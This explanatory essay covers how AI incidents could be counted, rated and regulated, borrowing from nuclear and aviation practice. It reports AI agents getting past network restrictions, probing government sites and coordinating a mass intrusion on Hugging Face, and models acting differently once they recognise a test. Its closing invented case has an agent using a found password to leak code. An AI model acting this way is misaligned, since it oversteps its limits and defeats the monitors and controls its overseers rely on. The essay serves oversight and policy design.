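Public databases provide totals for AI incidents of all kinds. The best known, the AI Incident Database, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Contributors submit incidents with links to published accounts, many of them news articles. The OECD has a similar database, for which it uses software to find incidents in the news.

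These counts partly follow press coverage. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen each year, and journalists write about 10% of them in the first year and 15% in the second. A database that relied on their articles would show a 50% rise, although the number of incidents had stayed the same. Growing use of AI would also increase the count, and neither database has a measure of exposure that could separate this effect from that of press coverage.

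There was also no consensus as of July 2025 on what an AI "incident" is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That paper's definition includes near misses as well as events that caused harm. A database that counts only harmful events would have fewer entries for the same year than one that uses this definition.

Anthropic's visa applications show how much such choices affect incident data. They could count as one incident or 20. They happened in May and August but became public in October, so a chart based on publication dates would show a rise in autumn. If Anthropic had not disclosed them and nobody else had noticed, they would not have appeared in the data.

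The databases are useful for finding examples of harm, especially kinds that no frontier-AI incident law covers, such as fraud and faked images. But a rising total of recorded incidents is poor evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous per use.

### Two decisions at OpenAI in September 2026

OpenAI responded to both kinds of evidence within about a week. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September, it had said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models if the work involved tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

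On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| | Training pause | Shelved release |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An incident during training | Results of internal tests |
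| What it showed | A safeguard had failed in practice | A model was not reliable enough |
| What stopped | Work with tools on the most capable models | The release of one model |

A single failure justified the pause because it proved that an agent could get past a restriction. It did not show how often this would happen, so OpenAI responded broadly. The tests indicated a problem with a particular model, so OpenAI could withhold that model and keep its others available.

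Either kind of evidence alone might not have been enough to find both problems. Tests of a finished model might not have revealed a weak restriction in a training environment. If OpenAI had waited for an incident before acting on GPT-6.1 Astra, the incident might have involved its customers.

Both decisions appear to have been voluntary. The state incident-reporting laws set no failure rate at which a company must hold back a model, and they do not require a pause after an incident report. OpenAI also decides for itself when its new safeguards are good enough to resume training.

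Outsiders cannot be sure which event led to the pause. The Press Trust of India's account points to the incident of 20 September, but the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

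## Which parts of these schemes can be used for AI developers?

To make developers pause work or hold back a model when a measure crosses a threshold, a regulator would need a rate that is comparable across companies and quarters. It would also need a way to judge how close a single event came to disaster. Nuclear regulators have both, but their methods depend on conditions that AI development only partly meets.

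### What should count as exposure?

An hour of reactor operation means much the same thing at every plant, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and each unit they could use has a drawback. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviewed 102 safety evaluations of AI agents and found 17 different units for an agent's attempts, from a single use of a tool to a minute of running time.

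| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | Easy to record | A model that works twice as fast has about twice as many chances to fail in an hour |
| Tasks | Close to what people use agents for | A one-minute question and a three-day project each count as one |
| Actions, such as commands and web requests | Close to the moment when something goes wrong | Most actions are harmless, and they can swamp the total |
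| Training runs | Covers failures before release | A company has few large runs, and they differ greatly in size |

The mix of tasks also matters. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. If OpenAI had halved the share of unsolved tasks and that ratio had stayed the same, the share of tasks discussed would have fallen by almost half, even though the model was no safer.

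*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. Suppose a model completes 90 million tasks without misusing a password. By the rule of three, its true rate of misuse is probably below 1 in 30 million tasks. But if only one task in 10,000 gave it access to a password it should not use, it had 9,000 opportunities for misuse, and the rate is probably below 1 in 3,000 opportunities.

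Exposure also has to include work inside the company. Bouke's review covers 22 incidents in which agents exceeded or tried to exceed their limits. Only one happened in ordinary deployment, and the others happened during evaluations, internal tests or training, which public usage figures don't include.

### Fast-changing models and very few developers

AI developers can collect data much faster than reactor owners. A popular model may complete more tasks in a week than a regulator needs to measure a common failure precisely. But its developer may replace the model within months, and the old record applies to the new model only if the two behave alike. One model may never produce enough data to measure rare failures.

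A company could compare each new model with the previous one, but this can hide a slow decline in safety. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), mature industries judge risk against a stable baseline, while AI developers often measure added risk against baselines that differ and shift. If a company accepted each model that was no more than 10% riskier than the last, the risk could more than double after eight releases, which a fixed limit would prevent.

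The NRC set its threshold between green and white so that about 95% of plants would be rated green. This method cannot work for eight companies, because the worst 5% would be less than half of one company. Airlines instead set alert levels from their own records, but they use a year of data, and an AI model may not be in service that long.

Companies' own thresholds do not provide a common standard either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers base them on capability test scores, while others use broad levels of risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) say in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that these differences make it hard for outsiders to compare companies or verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

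### What do tests and monitors miss?

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Bouke describes three intrusions by Google's Gemini during an evaluation. Each time, the model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. A test can therefore overstate the danger if a model attacks more freely when it thinks the target is fake.

A test can also understate the danger. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate is 0.5%. If its successor breaks the rule just as often in ordinary tasks but recognises 90% of its tests, the measured rate is 0.1%, and the successor looks five times safer although it is equally dangerous. Companies can reduce this problem by also measuring failures in real use, though they have to rely on monitoring to detect them.

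Automated monitoring misses some failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

Blocked attempts would be a useful precursor to count. Like a scram, each one requires a safeguard to act. Bouke cites a study in which agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another study, agents attempted them in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. Counting only successes would make the second group look safer, even though its agents attempted prohibited actions more often and the safeguards stopped more of them. In 79 of the 102 evaluations, Bouke found no distinction between blocked and successful attempts.

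### How close did an event come to disaster?

Nuclear analysts can estimate how much protection was left after an event because they have a model of accident paths and records of how often each part fails. AI analysts have descriptions of possible paths but no validated probabilities for them. For example, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses an engineering method to trace how people could lose control of an AI system. In one path, the operator does not shut the system down because the operator is wrong about its goals.

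Such a list can show an investigator which steps had already happened, but not how likely the remaining steps were. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) leaves open which small deviations are warnings of more serious ones and how far anyone can extrapolate from them.

The simplest substitute is to count the safeguards that failed and those that remained, as aviation specialists do for serious incidents. This count can mislead if one cause can defeat several safeguards. Suppose an agent and the AI monitor watching it each make a certain mistake one time in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will make it one time in 10,000, but if they are copies of the same model and always make it together, both will make it one time in 100. An analyst also has to check that each safeguard existed. In 19 of Bouke's 22 incidents, an environment that was meant to be isolated had an open route to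 the outside.

AI developers could also use a severity scale, but it has to separate actual harm from possible harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheme for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. In one of its ten cases, security researchers opened an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was rated 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database.

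The scale had no way to combine harm across categories, so it could underrate harm that was spread over several of them. Gomez and colleagues rated a wave of sexualised deepfakes at level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, although regulators clearly treated the harm as severe. Adding the scores would fix this, but someone would have to decide how much distress is equivalent to a given financial loss.

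Experts can estimate the chance that a near miss would have become a disaster, as long as they can also say they do not know. For trends in AI harm, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The same rule would suit near misses. If experts put the chance of disaster between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, an average of their answers would look much more precise than it is.

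### Are hundreds of agents one event or many?

Bouke lists the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, though about 700 agents took part. Sidhu and colleagues treat how to count incidents as an unsolved problem, including when a failure recurs or harms people in many places.

Whether agents fail independently affects any estimate of risk. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 0.1% chance of breaking out of a test. If they act independently, the chance that at least one breaks out is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%. If they all use the same model and share information, their failures may be linked, and the chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 70%. Information from one agent may also make the others more likely to break out, so the 0.1% figure may be wrong if it comes from testing agents in isolation.

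Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a cause and happen within a set period, then rating their combined severity. They borrow this rule from the EU's regulation of technology failures in finance. The rule suits the deepfakes, which users were producing at about 6,700 an hour at the peak, because each image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, while all of them together would rate 4 or 5.

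Investigators can treat the attack on Hugging Face as one event, because the agents involved were in contact with each other. The report should still record how many agents took part, since an attack by 700 agents is harder to stop than an attack by one. If agents in separate runs fail without contact, each run should count as a separate event in a rate, even if one investigation covers them all.

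Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so neither way of counting events works. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues propose tracking the rate of such harms and responding when it rises abnormally. Aggregate indicators transfer best to these harms, because there are many users and cases. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, and a stable rate could still be unacceptably high.

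### Deciding in advance what to report

An event-triggered scheme needs a definition of the triggering event that staff can apply under pressure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an unwanted, unplanned event that caused no loss but could have under different conditions. This covers the right kind of event, but it is too broad for software, where almost any error could cause a loss under some conditions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates incident reporting partly on whether it explicitly covers near misses, but that criterion does not settle what counts as one.

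*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more specific trigger for reporting. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", an argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in the case. For example, if the case said that the model could not help a novice attack the electricity grid, and a user got such help, the developer would have to report it even if the attack failed.

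Ortega argues that nuclear, aviation and biological safety rules all use clear criteria and include events that caused no harm. With such criteria, developers would do much of the difficult thinking before an incident, so they could notify the government within 24 hours of discovering one. Under the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, by contrast, staff would have to guess in the middle of a cyberattack whether it "could plausibly" cause serious harm.

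Ortega acknowledges that a developer could avoid reports by making fewer claims. He suggests that the government could review each case before release and require some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back some of the vagueness he wants to avoid. He also leaves open how much evidence is needed to "weaken" a claim.

His proposal covers only publicly released models, although he says developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. That extension now seems essential, since nearly all the incidents in Bouke's review happened outside ordinary deployment.

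Ortega's cases are a form of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case holds only under stated conditions. Its example allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompts and tools, after which the developer must write a new case. A reporting trigger based on these cases would therefore be updated along with the models. Critics of safety cases in other industries say that the cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

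Gomez and colleagues propose adding a short list of events that always require a response, even before anyone has confirmed harm. The list includes help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights and loss of the developer's control. They reason that a developer may detect a theft but never learn what the thief did with the model. The World Health Organization similarly requires notification of even a single case of smallpox. Such a list is probably the easiest part of these schemes to adopt, because it requires neither a rate nor a risk model.

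### Could regulators set a limit on risk?

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. In Britain, for example, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that such limits would help companies use safety resources consistently and make it harder for them to see a risk estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

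They also warn that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and that a strict limit on risk would reward companies for producing low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. A company can test whether a model helps novices carry out a cyberattack much more easily than it can estimate how many attacks would follow.

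Anterola and colleagues (2026) take up this approach, deriving common capability thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm. For AI that automates AI research, they use the observed rate of AI progress instead.

A regulator could not check a strict risk limit by waiting for accidents. In an example safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million years without such an event to show that the risk was lower. Incidents can still reveal a bad threshold, because if a model judged too weak to cause serious harm did cause it, some part of the reasoning must have been wrong.

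### Who should investigate?

Ortega would give one government agency the power to investigate an incident, with access to the model and the company's documents, and to order all relevant developers to fix what it found. The NRC similarly investigates events and makes rules. Combining these powers would let the agency act on its findings quickly.

However, if the same agency had approved the developer's national security case, it would have to investigate its own mistake. Aviation avoids this conflict by giving investigations to an authority independent of the regulator. For AI, a small independent body could investigate the worst events and publish its findings, while the regulator handled the other events and decided what companies must change.

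An investigator who arrives after an incident still depends on the company to report it. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see almost all the early signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them. Evaluators placed inside companies could reduce this problem. The nearest precedent is the NRC's resident inspectors. According to Ortega, the NRC assigned at least two to every plant after Three Mile Island. Evaluators at an AI company could check the exposure figures, look for blocked attempts in the logs and observe training runs that outsiders never see.

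On-site evaluators would need enough expertise to recognise a problem. The inspector at Davis-Besse knew about the boric acid but thought it insignificant. Evaluators would also need access to internal models and the right to report to someone outside the company. A company that pays its evaluators, or can send them away, would have influence over what they report.

The AI industry could run some of these checks itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how owners of US nuclear plants must belong to INPO, the nuclear industry's safety organisation, to buy insurance from their mutual insurer. INPO inspects the plants and issues report cards, which affect premiums. The paper considers this unusually effective self-regulation, with federal regulators as an important check. AI developers could set up a similar scheme, but a mutual insurer with only a few members could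 not spread the cost of a catastrophe very far. It would also struggle to set a fair premium without a record of accidents or a risk model.

### Is nuclear power a good model for AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, spreads as software that is hard to detect, and changes quickly. They also note that private companies lead its development and that experts disagree about its risks.

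Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ. It can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. If a nuclear policy would not work for AI, learning why is also useful.

Many of the objections concern proposals for treaties and an international agency, under which inspectors would have to find hidden software. They matter less for a national regulator that already knows which companies to watch. For safety measures, the most serious objections are the speed of change and the lack of a tested accident model. Hatz's reply justifies borrowing ideas such as precursors and fixed responses, but not copying a number such as the NRC's 1 in a million, which depends on accident models that do not exist for AI.

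Ortega defends the comparison differently, arguing that AI may soon threaten as many lives as nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. That is a reason to take AI incidents seriously, but industries with equally bad worst cases can still need different ways of measuring risk. AI developers are currently closer to the oil and aviation industries, which lack a full risk model and so often judge events by which barriers failed.

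### An invented incident

The following incident and rules are invented to show how a combined scheme might work. An AI company has 400 agents repairing its internal software. One agent cannot finish because a file is missing. It finds a password in a shared folder, uses it to get past a network restriction, and posts some of the company's code on a public website to ask for help. It leaves a note describing this method, and five other agents do the same. Three hours later, a monitor stops all six. Nobody outside the company has downloaded the code.

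| Step | What happens under the scheme | Does it rest on judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company's safety case says that agents cannot send files outside its network. The event weakens that claim, so the company must report it | Little, because the claim is specific |
| Notification | The company has 24 hours from the monitor's alert to notify the regulator | Little, unless staff first dismissed the alert as a false alarm |
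| Severity: actual harm | Level 1 of 5, because nobody downloaded the code | Some, because the website's records may be incomplete |
| Severity: possible harm | Level 4, because the same method could have released the model's weights | Yes. Experts have to decide which worse outcomes were realistic |
| Severity: protection left | The agents' training, the password and the network restriction failed. Only the monitor worked | Yes. Someone has to decide what counts as a safeguard, and whether a three-hour delay counts as working |
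| Response | A possible level 4 with one safeguard left requires an outside investigation and a pause in similar work | Yes. Someone has to decide which work is similar and when the repair is good enough |
| Entry in the quarterly rate | One event involving six agents | Yes. The agents shared a method, so the scheme groups them |

The response depends on how many safeguards remained, not how many failed. An analyst might count the password and the network restriction as one safeguard, because the password was enough to get past both. Two safeguards would then have failed instead of three, but one would still remain, so the response would be the same. But if experts rated the possible harm at level 3, the company might be allowed to run its own investigation. The regulator should therefore publish the reasons for the rating as well as the rating.

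Suppose the company's agents completed 2 million tasks that quarter and had two other reportable events, each involving one agent. That makes three events, or 1.5 per million tasks. The previous quarter had two events in the same number of tasks, so the increase could easily be due to chance. If the company had counted the six agents separately, the total would have been eight, and the rate would seem to have quadrupled.

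Blocked attempts give the regulator more data. Suppose they rose from 400 to 520 between the two quarters. A rise that large would be unlikely to happen by chance if the attempts were independent, but the company may have installed a better monitor or given its agents harder tasks. Evaluators could check for this by running the old and new models on the same sample of tasks with the same monitor.
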